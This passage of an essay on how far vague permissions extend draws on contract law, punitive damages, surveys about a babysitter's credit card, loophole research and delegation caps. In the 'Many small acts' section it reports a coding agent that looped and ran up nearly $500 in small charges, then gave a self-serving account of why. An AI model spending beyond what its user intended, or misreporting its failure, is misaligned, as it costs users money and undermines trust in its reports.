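| 1971 | 1,380,000 | 3,145,993 | 2.3 |
| 1972 | 1,500,000 | 3,325,037 | 2.2 |
| January to September 1973 | 1,125,000 | 2,401,979 | 2.1 |
| Whole period | 5,755,000 | 11,167,854 | 1.9 |

The utility lost for every year, but not always for the same reason. In 1970 even its largest demand was only about 60% above the estimate, and Margett based the decision on the utility's bad faith. The utility had increased its less predictable sales to other power companies almost sixfold, and Margett was convinced that the cheap oil had made this possible. In Margett's view, the utility had in effect made those companies silent partners in its contract. It had also considered releasing natural gas that it could have burned instead of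 oil, while demanding more oil from Hess.

The evidence for later years didn't fully explain why the utility needed so much more oil. Margett held that this didn't matter, because any demand for more than double the estimates was unreasonably disproportionate in the circumstances. But Margett refused to make double a fixed rule, and listed five factors for a court to consider: the size of the excess, whether the seller could have foreseen it, how far the market price exceeded the contract price, whether the price rise was due to chance, and why the buyer needed more.

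A ratio of two was enough here largely because of the money at stake. With oil at $4 or more, Hess would have given up at least $1.86 on every extra barrel. In 1971 the utility used about 1.77 million barrels more than the estimate, so Hess would have lost over $3 million. Nothing in the contract suggested that Hess had agreed to take that risk. The parties had also written their estimates down, so their expectations were less in doubt than the grocer's unspoken 200.

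The comparison with agency is limited because the utility and Hess were on opposite sides of a bargain, and the utility could pursue its own interests as long as it acted in good faith. A clerk must protect the grocer's interests, so we might expect her to stop sooner. But courts should be equally careful not to turn her baseline into a cap. In a later dispute over electricity contracts, available on the legal research site Cetient, the buyer claimed the contracts' estimates were absolute maximums, while the sellers claimed they could increase their output well beyond them. The court rejected both positions and held the sellers to the parties' reasonable expectations, which the estimates quantified.

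### Single-digit ratios for punitive damages

Judges come closer to a tenfold threshold when they review punitive damages, which a jury awards to punish a defendant, in addition to compensatory damages for the victim's loss. Jurors usually have wide discretion over the amount, so they too have a power without a stated maximum.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell et al* (2003) arose from a fatal car accident that Curtis Campbell caused. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle the claims against him for the $50,000 his policy covered. It assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe and went to trial, where the jury awarded $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the amount above the policy limit. The Campbells sued, and the Utah courts eventually awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

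Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six of the nine justices, found the punishment unconstitutional. He declined to set a maximum ratio, but said that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. He had "no doubt" that there was a presumption against a ratio of 145 to 1. He allowed that a higher ratio might be fair if an especially bad act had caused only a small economic loss. He thought 1 to 1 might be the constitutional limit when the compensation was already substantial, and suggested that the right award in this case was probably close to that.

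Kennedy's approach has the same structure as the heuristic, with a ratio, a presumption that starts at about ten, and room for specific facts to rebut it. The justification is different, because Kennedy wanted defendants to have fair notice of how severely a state might punish them and wasn't trying to work out what anyone had meant to permit. The ruling is therefore little evidence that grantors usually object to a tenfold excess, though it does suggest that a rough ratio can be useful to people who don't want it to decide every case. Even in punitive damages, Kennedy treated the ratio as only one of three considerations and the defendant's blameworthiness as the most important.

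The three dissenters thought the Court shouldn't have been doing this at all. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that nobody could apply its approach in a principled way, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have left the matter to the states. Ginsburg also noticed a problem with any test based on a ratio. In an earlier case, the Court had upheld punitive damages that were 526 times the actual damages. The Court could describe the ratio as 10 to 1 by comparing the award with the loss the victims would have suffered if the defendant's scheme had succeeded.

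### Choosing the baseline

The clerk could do the same with her 2,000 apples. They are 10 times the 200 that the grocer keeps on hand. If she usually brings back 100 apples from a trip, they are 20 times the usual amount. If small grocers in the area buy 600 at harvest time, they are just over 3 times that. The utility in Margett's case tried something similar when it argued that its use over the whole contract was less than twice the total estimate. That was true only because the modest excess of 1970 brought down the average.

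The numbers in these comparisons are all accurate. The right baseline is the one closest to what the grantor would expect for this task, so the harvest figure is relevant only if the grocer follows the local custom. To choose a baseline, the clerk has to consider the evidence about purpose, custom and past dealings that the heuristic was supposed to let her avoid. The heuristic saves her work only when all the sensible baselines give roughly the same answer. If the purchase is well over ten times some baselines and well under ten times others, she has good reason to ask.

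The heuristic produces false alarms when the baseline is very small. A babysitter who normally pays $2 to park near the playground might pay $20 on the day of a parade. That is a tenfold increase, but few parents would call it a misuse of their card. Kennedy made an exception for small losses partly because even a modest punishment can be many times a trivial sum. The obvious remedy is to require that the excess also be large in absolute terms, although what counts as large depends on the grantor's means, since an extra $18 matters to a student with $30 left until payday.

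When the baseline is large, an order-of-magnitude threshold is too high. An agent buying a house for a couple who expect to pay about $400,000 could ruin them by paying $800,000, which is only twice the baseline. And if the grantor has never done anything similar, there is no baseline. If the store has never ordered pears, the clerk has no usual order to compare hers with. She could use the store's usual order of apples instead, but then she has to decide how similar the two fruits are as products.

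### Emergencies and cheap harms

A homeowner who leaves for a month might tell a house-sitter to "do what is needed". In an ordinary month, the house needs about $50 of supplies and small repairs. Then a pipe bursts, and the only available plumber charges $900. That is 18 times the usual amount, but the house-sitter should obviously pay it. The water coming through the ceiling could count as specific evidence that rebuts the presumption. Alternatively, $50 could be the wrong baseline, and the house-sitter should compare the bill with what emergency plumbers usually charge.

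The second description is more useful, because an emergency doesn't remove every limit. If the plumber offers to replace all the pipes in the house for $9,000, the house-sitter can't approve it just because one burst. She may stop the leak and prevent further damage, but the rest can usually wait until the owner answers the phone.

The heuristic also misses harms that don't depend on cost. Suppose the babysitter takes a six-year-old to have her ears pierced for $30. An afternoon at the movies might have cost more, so comparing prices wouldn't reveal a problem, yet many parents would be angrier about the earrings than about the amusement park. A sitter who posts the children's photographs on a public website spends nothing. Van Buren's search of the license plate database was no larger than the searches his department allowed, but it was wrong because of his reason for running it.

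Sometimes a different measure helps. The amusement park trip looks more extreme in miles from home or hours out of contact than in dollars, and the photographs reach far more people than the parent would expect. But no ratio captures what is wrong with piercing a child's ears. The parent would object to the kind of act, and in particular to being unable to undo it. An agent who checks only the ratio will miss this, so she needs to ask first whether the grantor would expect that kind of act.

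### Many small acts

An agent can also go far beyond a permission without taking any single large action. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, published by Semafor, the technology journalist Albergotti (2026) described how this happened to him with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. His account was set to buy another $5 of credit whenever it ran low, and he had never limited how often this could happen. After a glitch erased his chats, he asked Codex to revive one of his more ambitious projects, and it got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data repeatedly. Albergotti was traveling in Europe with a poor connection and wasn't checking on it. On some days OpenAI charged him more than 20 times. The charges totaled just under $500, and he got no refund.

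Each charge was exactly the size he had agreed to, so comparing any one of the almost one hundred consecutive charges with the usual charge would have given a ratio of 1. The excess was great in Raz's sense, but clear only to someone who added up the charges. The money also probably didn't serve his purpose, since he wanted a finished project and had no use for repeated reviews of the same data. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken the prompt, which Codex had also written, "too literally". That explanation came from the system that had failed, so it isn't strong evidence of what went wrong. Albergotti mostly blamed himself for giving the software too much access to his wallet.

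The heuristic would have worked better on a running total. Albergotti says only that his earlier spending was "pretty low", but if it was $10 a month, his total for the month would have reached ten times that at the twentieth charge, possibly on the first bad day, with about $400 still unspent. The period matters as much as the amount, because an agent that checks only a daily total could spend just under the threshold every day for a year. A total for the whole task would expose this, but the agent would have to recognize that a hundred separate charges belonged to one task.

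A running total is still not enough if the baseline moves. If the clerk buys 20% more apples on every trip and compares each purchase only with the previous one, the ratio stays at 1.2, but after thirteen increases she is buying over ten times the original 200. She can prevent this by comparing each purchase with the last amount the grocer approved.

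## How ordinary people judge the limits of a permission

Barrett's verdict on the babysitter depends on a claim about how ordinary people understand instructions. The order-of-magnitude heuristic depends on a similar claim, that people who want something unusual tend to say so. *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (Tobia, Walters and Slocum, 2024) tested Barrett's claim with a survey. Most respondents disagreed with her, and the 8% figure that Blackman reported comes from the paper.

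The researchers recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analyzed the answers of the 475 who passed their checks. Everyone read about a parent who hires a sitter to look after young children from Saturday morning to Sunday night. The parent gives the sitter a credit card and the instruction "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant then read one of five endings, so roughly 95 people judged each. Participants said whether the sitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the sitter's response was on a scale from 1 to 7.

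| What the sitter did | Share who said the sitter violated the instruction | Mean reasonableness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie to watch with the children | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games with the children and never used the credit card | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Used the credit card only to rent a movie and watched it alone | 89% | 3.32 |
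| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

The article's table gives 89% for the movie that the sitter watched alone, but its text and statistical estimates give 85%. The difference doesn't affect the main result.

### Breaking an instruction and responding to it badly

Participants thought that hiring the alligator was about as unreasonable as renting a movie and watching it alone. But almost everyone said the sitter who rented the movie had violated the instruction, while only a tenth said the same of the sitter who hired the alligator. Evidently, people could think a sitter had used the card foolishly and still think she had done what the parent told her to do.

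This is close to the distinction between scope and discretion. Most participants seem to have regarded the alligator as a bad choice among acts the parent had permitted. The movie was different because the sitter spent the parent's money on herself, which is self-dealing. Tobia and colleagues ended every story, including the one about the movie, with "The kids have fun over the weekend," so participants weren't simply excusing every act that turned out well.

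Tobia and colleagues also asked whether the sitter had complied with the instruction's literal meaning and whether she had supported its purpose. Answers about whether she had violated the instruction correlated at 0.67 with answers about literal meaning and at 0.49 with answers about purpose. Ratings of reasonableness correlated at 0.63 with answers about purpose. So people seem to rely mostly on the words when they decide whether someone broke an instruction, and purpose seems to matter more when they decide whether the person responded to it sensibly.

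The correlation with literal meaning may be inflated, though, because the same people answered both "Did she violate the instruction?" and "Did she violate its literal meaning?", which are nearly the same question. Tobia and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

### What changes when the question changes

The law professor Ilan Wurman objected that asking whether someone violated an instruction invites a literal answer. He thought people would almost certainly have answered differently if asked whether the instruction authorized the sitter's trip to the amusement park, or how a reasonable person would have interpreted it. Tobia and colleagues tested both questions in a follow-up with 445 participants. Again, only 8% said that the sitter had violated the instruction. 85% said that the instruction had authorized the trip, but only 57% said that an ordinary person would understand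 it to allow the trip.

As Tobia and colleagues point out, the majority sided with the sitter every time, but rewording the question raised the share against her from 8% to 43%, a large change. The question that divided people most evenly is also the closest to the test in agency law, which is what a reasonable agent would take the grantor to want. The match is imperfect because people had to guess how others would read the instruction, and someone could think the trip was allowed but expect most people to be stricter.

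The survey's instruction also differs from Barrett's "Make sure the kids have fun" because the words "Use this credit card" make spending part of the instruction. A sitter who plays card games all weekend has literally disobeyed, which is probably why many of the 49% said so. Tobia and colleagues take this result as a sign that people object when an agent does too little with her authority, but respondents may only have noticed the word "use." The figure fell to 30% in the follow-up.

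The survey also left out that Barrett's sitter takes the children on a "road trip" and that the park is out of town, two details that made the trip seem excessive. Participants learned about the park and the hotel but not the distance, so some may have imagined a park that the parent could reach in half an hour.

### Would parents answer differently?

Blackman, who has two young children, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that he would be "incensed" by the trip and would almost certainly fire the sitter. His father told him he would probably have called the police if a sitter had taken the children to Six Flags without permission. Blackman suspected that the survey had reached too few parents, since they may not have time for a five-minute task that pays $1.

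The original survey didn't record which participants had children. Tobia and colleagues calculated that, even if all of the 8% who objected to the trip were parents, most parents could have agreed with Barrett only if no more than 16% of participants had children. In the follow-up, 38% of participants had children. Of the parents who read about the amusement park, 7% said the sitter had violated the instruction, as did 10% of the people who had hired a babysitter.

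Each participant read only one ending, so only about 34 parents and 19 people who had hired a sitter would have judged the amusement park ending, and 10% of 19 is about two people. Groups this small can't show whether parents are slightly stricter than everyone else, but the results make it very unlikely that most parents would give Blackman's answer to this question.

Blackman may also have been answering a question other than whether the sitter broke the instruction. A parent can be furious with a sitter who stayed within her instructions, and can decide never to hire her again because she showed poor judgment. Participants rated the trip more than two points less reasonable than pizza and a movie, so many might have sympathized with an angry parent. That anger is better evidence that the parent wouldn't have agreed to the trip than that the sitter broke the instruction.

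### Somin's concession

Somin, who used the example of the contractor and the deck, had expected people to agree with Barrett. In *Of Babysitters and Major Questions*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he concedes that he was wrong about this and that the survey is evidence against his view. He also doubts Blackman's explanation, because most American adults have had at least one child.

But Somin thinks the babysitter is a poor test. A sitter in charge of the children for a whole weekend already has sweeping authority over them, so the trip may extend it only modestly. Parents would also give that job only to someone they trust or someone who comes highly recommended. Somin, who babysat a lot as a teenager, remembers having more freedom when he stayed all day or already knew the children. If participants imagined a trusted professional, they may have assumed the sort of context Barrett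 treated as an exception, such as a sitter who had taken the children on trips before.

Somin makes a similar point about money. He estimates that a sitter might earn $20 to $25 an hour and that the hotel and tickets might add $200 to $300. If the parent pays for all 36 or so hours, the sitter's wages are $720 to $900, and the trip adds about 22% to 42%, which looks like a moderate extra cost.

The sitter's wages are a questionable baseline, however, because the parent gave her the card to entertain the children. Suppose pizza, ice cream and a movie would have cost $60. On Somin's estimate, the trip cost three to five times that, well below the heuristic's threshold. But his estimate seems low for two days at a park with several people. If the trip cost $900, it would be 15 times the ordinary amount. Tobia and colleagues varied what the sitter did and didn't mention a price in any of the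 endings, so their results don't show how much more than usual she could spend before people said she had gone too far.

Somin wants surveys with a wider range of vague permissions, drawn from both everyday life and law, including some between people who have no reason to trust each other. His objections show why the 8% may not apply to other permissions, but it still counts against Barrett's claim about this one, which she chose because she thought its answer was common sense.

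### When more depends on the answer

Wurman defends the major questions doctrine by arguing that ordinary people find words less clear when the stakes are high. If he is right, the instruction "buy apples for the store" might plainly cover 220 apples but become unclear when the clerk is about to spend the store's savings.

His argument starts from a story that philosophers use to study knowledge. Bob and his wife want to deposit money on a Friday, but the lines at the bank are long. Bob suggests coming back the next day and says he knows the bank will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, the timing doesn't much matter. In another, an important check will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday. Many philosophers have thought that Bob knows the bank will be open in the low-stakes version but not in the high-stakes one.

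Tobia and colleagues gave each of 469 people one of the versions. Most people thought Bob knew whether the stakes were low or high, though slightly fewer did when they were high. When the stakes were low, 95% agreed that Bob's claim to know was true, compared with 86% when they were high. On a stricter question, which let people answer that Bob only thinks he knows, 78% said he knows when the stakes were low and 66% when they were high.

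Next, participants read a sentence that Bob's wife had found on the bank's website. There were four versions, ranging from "The bank is open on Saturdays" to "The bank is open during regular business hours." Some were much clearer than others, but the stakes had no detectable effect on whether participants found a sentence clear. The law professor Ryan Doerfler pointed out that the stakes were Bob's, not the participants', so the follow-up asked whether the sentence was clear *to Bob*. The stakes again had no significant effect. For "The bank is closed on Sundays," 38% chose "unclear" when the stakes were low and 29% when they were high, the opposite of what Wurman's argument predicts.

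Bob wasn't acting under anyone's permission, and the bank had definite opening hours that he could look up. The grocer's instruction doesn't specify a number. The results therefore don't show that people would treat buying 40 apples and buying 4,000 alike. They do count against the general idea that people find the same words less clear whenever more depends on them.

High stakes may instead affect whether people are ready to act on what they believe. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou in which participants imagined that they had proofread a joint paper and told their coauthor, Hannah, that they knew it had no typos. Hannah then told them something new and asked whether they stood by the claim. When she said only that she liked the Backstreet Boys, 94% stood by it, compared with 76% when she said that her scholarship depended on the paper and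 42% when she said that she had found many typos in papers they had proofread before. A clerk might similarly feel sure that "buy apples" covers 600 apples and still hesitate to buy that many when the bill is large.

### Letter and purpose in other rules

Legal philosophers have argued since 1958 about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. H. L. A. Hart thought the word "vehicle" settles the clear cases. Lon Fuller asked about a group that wants to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule was meant to keep memorials out.

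In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida tested how people judge whether someone has broken a rule when the rule's text and purpose conflict. Both influenced participants' judgments, but text had more influence overall. Moral purposes affected their answers in conditions that encouraged a spontaneous response, while participants who had to think analytically kept closer to the text.

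This could matter when a grantor complains. A grocer who sees 1,000 apples arrive may react at once to how badly they serve the store. A paid survey participant, who faces attention checks and doesn't have to pay for the apples, may be more inclined to compare the act with the words of the instruction. If so, the 8% could underestimate how many people would say at the front door that the sitter had broken the instruction.

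*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022), a larger project with 5,794 participants in all, found that people in 15 countries tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit, though the tendency varied a lot between countries. Legal experts were more literal than other people because they were better at setting aside their moral opinion of the act. Tobia was one of the paper's many coauthors, so it isn't wholly independent support for the babysitter survey.

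Some participants played a game in which two people had to give matching interpretations without communicating. Rewarding them for matching made their interpretations more literal. Hannikainen and colleagues explain that people who disagree about what is right can still predict how others will read the words. That is a good reason for strangers to go by the text of a public rule. It applies less to a clerk who has worked for the grocer for years, since she can predict what the grocer wants as well as what the words mean, and may also be able to call and ask.

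People don't always apply rules literally. Tobia and colleagues mention earlier research in which most people agreed that a bicycle is a vehicle, but most also denied that "no vehicles in the park" bans bicycles. People read that prohibition narrowly and the permission in the babysitter survey broadly, and both readings favored the person who might have broken the rule. Perhaps people just hesitate to accuse someone of a violation if nothing bad has happened. The two results can't establish that, but an experiment on permissions would need to rule it out.

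### Complying with the words to defeat the aim

Psychologists have also studied people who follow an instruction's words while knowing that the speaker wanted something else. *Loopholes* (2025), by the cognitive scientist Sophie Bridgers and her colleagues, begins with an incident from the Russian Revolution. Officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block several thousand marching mill workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses across the road and kept still while the workers ducked underneath and marched on.

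Children do the same thing on a smaller scale. When one of the researchers told a child that it was "time to put the tablet down", the child put it down on the table and went on watching a movie. For *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (2021), Bridgers, Laura Schulz and Tomer Ullman surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that this behavior was frequent and took many forms.

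In the three 2025 studies with adults, people used loopholes most often with equals or with those who had authority over them. They reliably told loopholes apart from both real compliance and refusal. They expected others to use loopholes mainly when the two sides wanted different things and open refusal would have bad consequences.

Bridgers and her colleagues wrote 36 stories, each with a compliant, a loophole and a noncompliant ending. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes one in which somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in a printer. The worker can fill the printer, add a single sheet or refuse. One sheet arguably counts as "some paper", but everyone involved knows it isn't what the person wanted.

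This research makes the babysitter survey harder to interpret. Tobia and colleagues let people choose only between "followed" and "violated". Participants who thought the sitter had obeyed the parent's words but ignored what the parent meant had to pick one, and many may have picked "followed". If people can recognize loopholes as a separate category, a survey should include that category as an answer.

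Using a loophole is different from overreaching. The worker with the single sheet knowingly does less than the speaker wants, while an overreaching clerk usually does more and may believe that the grocer will be pleased. A clerk who exploits the lack of a stated number to do the orchard's owner a favor is using a loophole, but one who misjudges how fast apples sell is not.

People tend to treat loopholes more leniently than open refusal. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) describe earlier work in which adults and children thought loopholes had less serious consequences than refusal. Their own research indicates that a loophole seems worse when it also involves a moral violation. So someone who says that an agent "technically" followed an instruction may still blame her, though perhaps less than if she had disobeyed outright.

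### Judging a permission after the event

In every scenario in the survey, the children had a happy weekend with the sitter. No respondent read about a child who broke an arm at the park or was terrified by the alligator. Research on other decisions suggests that such an ending could have changed the respondents' answers.

In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that carried a known risk of death. The students had all the information the physician had, but they judged his thinking more favorably if they read that the patient had survived than if they read that the patient had died. In some versions, participants were asked how willing they would be to let the decision maker decide for them, and they were more willing after a good outcome.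 Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such judgments, but their own judgments still showed this effect, which psychologists call outcome bias.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. When others judged the same decision after a flood, most found the city negligent.

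People also misremember their own expectations. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember them as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened.

None of these researchers asked what a permission covered, and people may be better at ignoring outcomes when they judge authority than when they judge skill. But a grocer faces all of these difficulties when she has to say what her limit was. If the apples rotted, she may think the clerk should have foreseen it. If the clerk might have to pay for the apples beyond the limit, she also has a financial reason to name a low number, and the clerk has one to remember a high number.

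She may also never have had a specific number in mind, so evidence from before the purchase is more useful than her testimony, especially if she produced that evidence for some other reason. A weekly budget or a message complaining about last month's waste can show roughly what she would have accepted, but not necessarily whether the clerk knew it.

### An experiment on amounts

A better experiment would give everyone a baseline and vary only the amount. Participants could play the grocer, who has told a clerk to "buy apples for the store". They would learn that the store usually keeps 200 apples and that apples cost 50 cents each. Some would write down the largest purchase they would accept before finding out what the clerk did. Others would say whether they would accept a single amount, chosen at random from 220, 350, 600, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 apples.

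Comparing the yes-or-no answers with the numbers that other people write down would show whether the limit depends on how someone asks about it. If half of the first group would accept 600 apples, but only a fifth of the second group write down 600 or more, it would be a mistake to take either result as showing the limit that grocers had in mind before they were asked.

A separate group would play the grocer after the purchase. All of them would learn how many apples the clerk bought. Some would also learn that the apples sold, some that they rotted, and the rest nothing more. Using different people before and after means that nobody has to defend a number they have already given. For each amount, the difference between the groups would show how much the purchase and its outcome change people's answers. Six amounts and three versions of the outcome make 18 stories, and with 100 people per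 story, the margin of error for each percentage would be about ten points either way.

A last group would play the clerk and say how many apples they would buy without checking. Their answers would show how well agents can guess what grantors will accept, which outside observers' answers alone can't show.

Researchers should choose the questions as carefully as the amounts. Participants should say separately whether the clerk followed the instruction, whether she could reasonably have thought the grocer would accept the purchase, whether her decision was sensible, and who should pay for any surplus. They should also be able to answer that she followed the words of the instruction but not what the grocer meant.

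If people think only the words matter, most of them should say the clerk followed the instruction even when she bought 4,000 apples. If the order-of-magnitude heuristic is a good guide, very few grocers should agree beforehand to 2,000. The limits grocers write down would also give an estimate of σ, the heuristic model's measure of uncertainty, for a clerk who knows the store but not the grocer. For example, σ would be about 0.5 if the median limit were 400 apples and 16% of grocers would accept 1,265 or more.

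Repeating the experiment with a baseline of $4 and another of $4,000 would show whether people care about the ratio or the dollar amount. Nobody loses anything in a hypothetical scenario, so at least one version should use real money. Each grantor could receive $20, let another participant spend some of it on supplies for a task, and keep whatever was left. The grantor would write down a limit and seal it in an envelope before the other participant spent anything.

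## Who should settle an unclear limit: asking first or fixing caps

A clerk who can't tell whether the grocer would accept 600 apples can telephone from the orchard to ask, or the grocer can give her a maximum before she leaves. A call settles only one purchase, but the clerk can describe the fruit and the price when she makes it. The grocer only has to set a maximum once, though it has to suit whatever she finds at the orchard.

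Economists who study law often want a loss to fall on whoever could have prevented it with the least effort or expense. Rasmusen (2004) applies this "least-cost avoider" principle to contracts that an agent makes and the principal would immediately want to disown. Whether the clerk or the grocer is the least-cost avoider depends on the circumstances. The grocer can name a maximum in seconds if she knows roughly what she would accept, but it is much harder if the right amount depends on prices she hasn't seen. A clerk with a telephone can easily call to ask, unless the grocer can't be reached.

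### When the law expects an agent to ask

Under *Ireland v Livingston*, the grantor bears the risk of an ambiguous order if the agent honestly adopts a fair reading of it. The English Court of Appeal qualified this in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), where Lord Justice Robert Goff held that the agent must also have acted reasonably. He thought that if the order was obviously ambiguous and there was time to ask, it might well be right for the agent to get it clarified first, especially with modern communications. An agent who notices two readings and picks one without asking may therefore lose the rule's protection.

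This duty applies to unclear instructions, and an unwise instruction can be clear. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer, Fiona Philipp, into sending £700,000 abroad, and she sued the bank for carrying out her instructions. According to the law firm Hausfeld's note on the case, *The Supreme Court determines the Quincecare duty’s capacity*, a bank must make inquiries when it is unclear what the customer has instructed or whether she has authorized the payment. Philipp had given clear instructions herself, so the bank didn't have to question them. The grocer's instruction is different because she hasn't made clear how many apples she wants.

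*Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*, drafted by legal scholars in the Study group on a European Civil Code and the Acquis Group, spells out the duty further. Under its rules, an agent who learns something that calls for a decision by the principal must ask for a direction. If the principal doesn't give one, the agent may act on what the principal could be expected to want, given the information and directions the agent already has.

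### When a question is worth its cost

None of these rules tells the clerk how much doubt is enough to justify a call. A simple calculation does. Let *p* be the chance that a purchase is outside the scope of her permission, which she might estimate from its size and what she knows of the grocer. Let *L* be the loss if it is outside, *V* the gain if it is within, and *c* the cost of asking, including both people's time and any delay. If we assume that the grocer answers correctly and the clerk obeys, her three options have these expected values:

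- Buying without asking: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*
- Asking first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*
- Buying nothing: 0

The gain is the same in the first two lines, so asking is better than buying without asking whenever *pL* is greater than *c*.

Suppose the grocer has mentioned that she is supplying a county fair. The clerk finds 1,600 apples for $800 and thinks there is an 8% chance, *p*, that the grocer doesn't want them. The apples can't be returned, so the whole $800 would be lost if she doesn't. A call would cost $10. The expected loss from not asking is 8% of $800, or $64, so the clerk should call even though she is 92% sure the grocer wants the apples. At this price, the clerk could skip the call only if *p* were below 1.25%.

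The call is worthwhile even if the grocer has never thought about a limit. Her "yes" gives the clerk a new permission.

The loss can be non-financial. A parent whose sitter takes the children away overnight loses the chance to decide where they sleep, and no refund makes up for that. The sitter can't measure this loss exactly, but texting the parent first takes so little effort that she doesn't need an exact measure to justify it.

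### When the grantor cannot answer

If the grocer is on a plane until evening and the orchard's offer ends at noon, the clerk can only buy or walk away. Buying is better if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*. With the same figures, the possible gain must be at least $70 to make up for the $64 expected loss. If the clerk expects a $400 profit from the fair, she should buy the apples. At even odds, the possible gain would have to be at least as large as the possible loss.

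This calculation can't create authority, though. Suppose the clerk thinks there is an 80% chance that a purchase is outside her permission. The store will gain $5,000 if the grocer approves and lose $800 if she doesn't. On average the purchase makes money, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000 and 80% of $800 is $640. But the clerk believes the grocer probably wouldn't want it, so under the American Law Institute's test she has no actual authority to go ahead. The calculation can help an agent choose between acts she reasonably thinks are permitted and decide when to ask.

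The clerk often has better choices than all or nothing. She could buy 200 apples and ask the orchard to hold the rest until evening.

English law has a doctrine called "agency of necessity" for agents who must act without an answer from their principal. *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* traces it to the needs of shipping, where the law allowed cargo to be sold or a vessel pledged to raise money for the rest of a voyage. Courts normally look for an existing contract between the two sides and evidence that the goods are perishable. Judges have never been comfortable with the doctrine, and one called it a "strange notion".

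The agent must also have been unable to get instructions. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a cargo of tomatoes from Jersey reached Weymouth late, and a strike then delayed the unloading. When the railway company found that some of the fruit was going bad, it sold the tomatoes locally without contacting the owner. The court held the company liable because it could have asked him. Even if the company had judged the market correctly, the tomatoes were his, and he could have chosen to risk sending them on to London.

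The European model rules are slightly more generous and don't require an emergency. They let an agent go beyond her mandate if she has a reasonable ground for doing so, has no reasonable opportunity to find out what the principal wants, and has no reason to think the principal would object. Under these rules the clerk could probably buy the apples for the fair while the grocer is on a flight, but not if the grocer would land before the offer closed.

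### Too many questions

The grocer didn't want to think about apples, so she sent a clerk to the orchard. If the clerk calls her about each of 40 small decisions in a day, the calls cost $400 and defeat the purpose of sending a clerk.

The cost rule avoids most of these calls. With *c* at $10, a possible loss of $40 justifies a call only if the chance of overreach is above 25%, and a possible loss of less than $10 never does. This is reasonable for one small purchase, but not for a long series of them. In Albergotti's case, each $5 charge by the coding agent was too small to justify a question, but the total of nearly $500 was enough to justify one. The agent should apply the rule to the total she expects to spend on a task and ask about it once.

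Agents also don't always weigh mistakes against interruptions the way the rule assumes. A clerk who has to pay for her mistakes but doesn't mind interrupting the grocer will call too often. An agent that bears none of the loss has little reason of its own to call. Software agents are in that position, since nobody can make them pay.

Asking many trivial questions may also make the answers to important ones less reliable. A grocer who has said "yes, fine" to 30 harmless questions may say it to the next one without listening. Suppose she approves a fraction *q* of the purchases she would have refused on reflection. Asking then prevents only (1 − *q*)*pL* of the expected loss. If *q* is 90%, a call about the $800 purchase saves $6.40 on average and is no longer worth $10.

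A clerk can make fewer calls by asking a broader question, such as "What's the most I should ever buy without checking?" The answer is a cap that covers every later trip.

### The best cap in a simple model

Economists have studied how to set such caps since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analyzed delegation to an agent who knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to choose well, so she can only decide which choices to allow. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved an important version of the problem in 1991, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out when a simple cap is the best rule in *Optimal Delegation* (2008).

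In the simplest case, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows the right amount but always wants *b* more. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the amount the agent chooses and the right amount, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

If we count in thousands of apples, this could describe a market stall whose trade depends on the weather. On any day it needs between 0 and 1,000 apples. The clerk knows how many, but she hates running out and always wants 200 more than the stall needs, so *b* is 0.2.

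If the owner orders the same amount every day, the best amount is 500 apples, the average of what the stall needs, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she instead leaves the clerk completely free, every order is 200 apples too large, and the loss is *b*², or 0.040. The owner therefore loses less by accepting the clerk's bias than by ignoring what the clerk knows.

A cap improves on both. Call it *k*. The clerk hits the cap whenever the stall needs more than *k* − *b*, and on those days she buys exactly *k*. When errors are squared, the best single amount for a group of days is the average of what those days need. On the days when the clerk hits the cap, the need is spread evenly between *k* − *b* and 1, so its average is halfway between them. Setting *k* equal to that average gives

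*k* = (*k* − *b* + 1)/2, and therefore *k* = 1 − *b*.

The stall's best cap is 800 apples. When the stall needs 300, the clerk buys 500, as she would without a cap. When it needs 700, she wants 900 but buys 800. On the busiest days, when the stall could sell 1,000, it runs 200 short. The expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, or about 0.029.

| Rule for the clerk | Expected loss | Typical error (square root of the loss) |
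|---|---|---|
| Cap of 800 apples | 0.029 | 171 apples |
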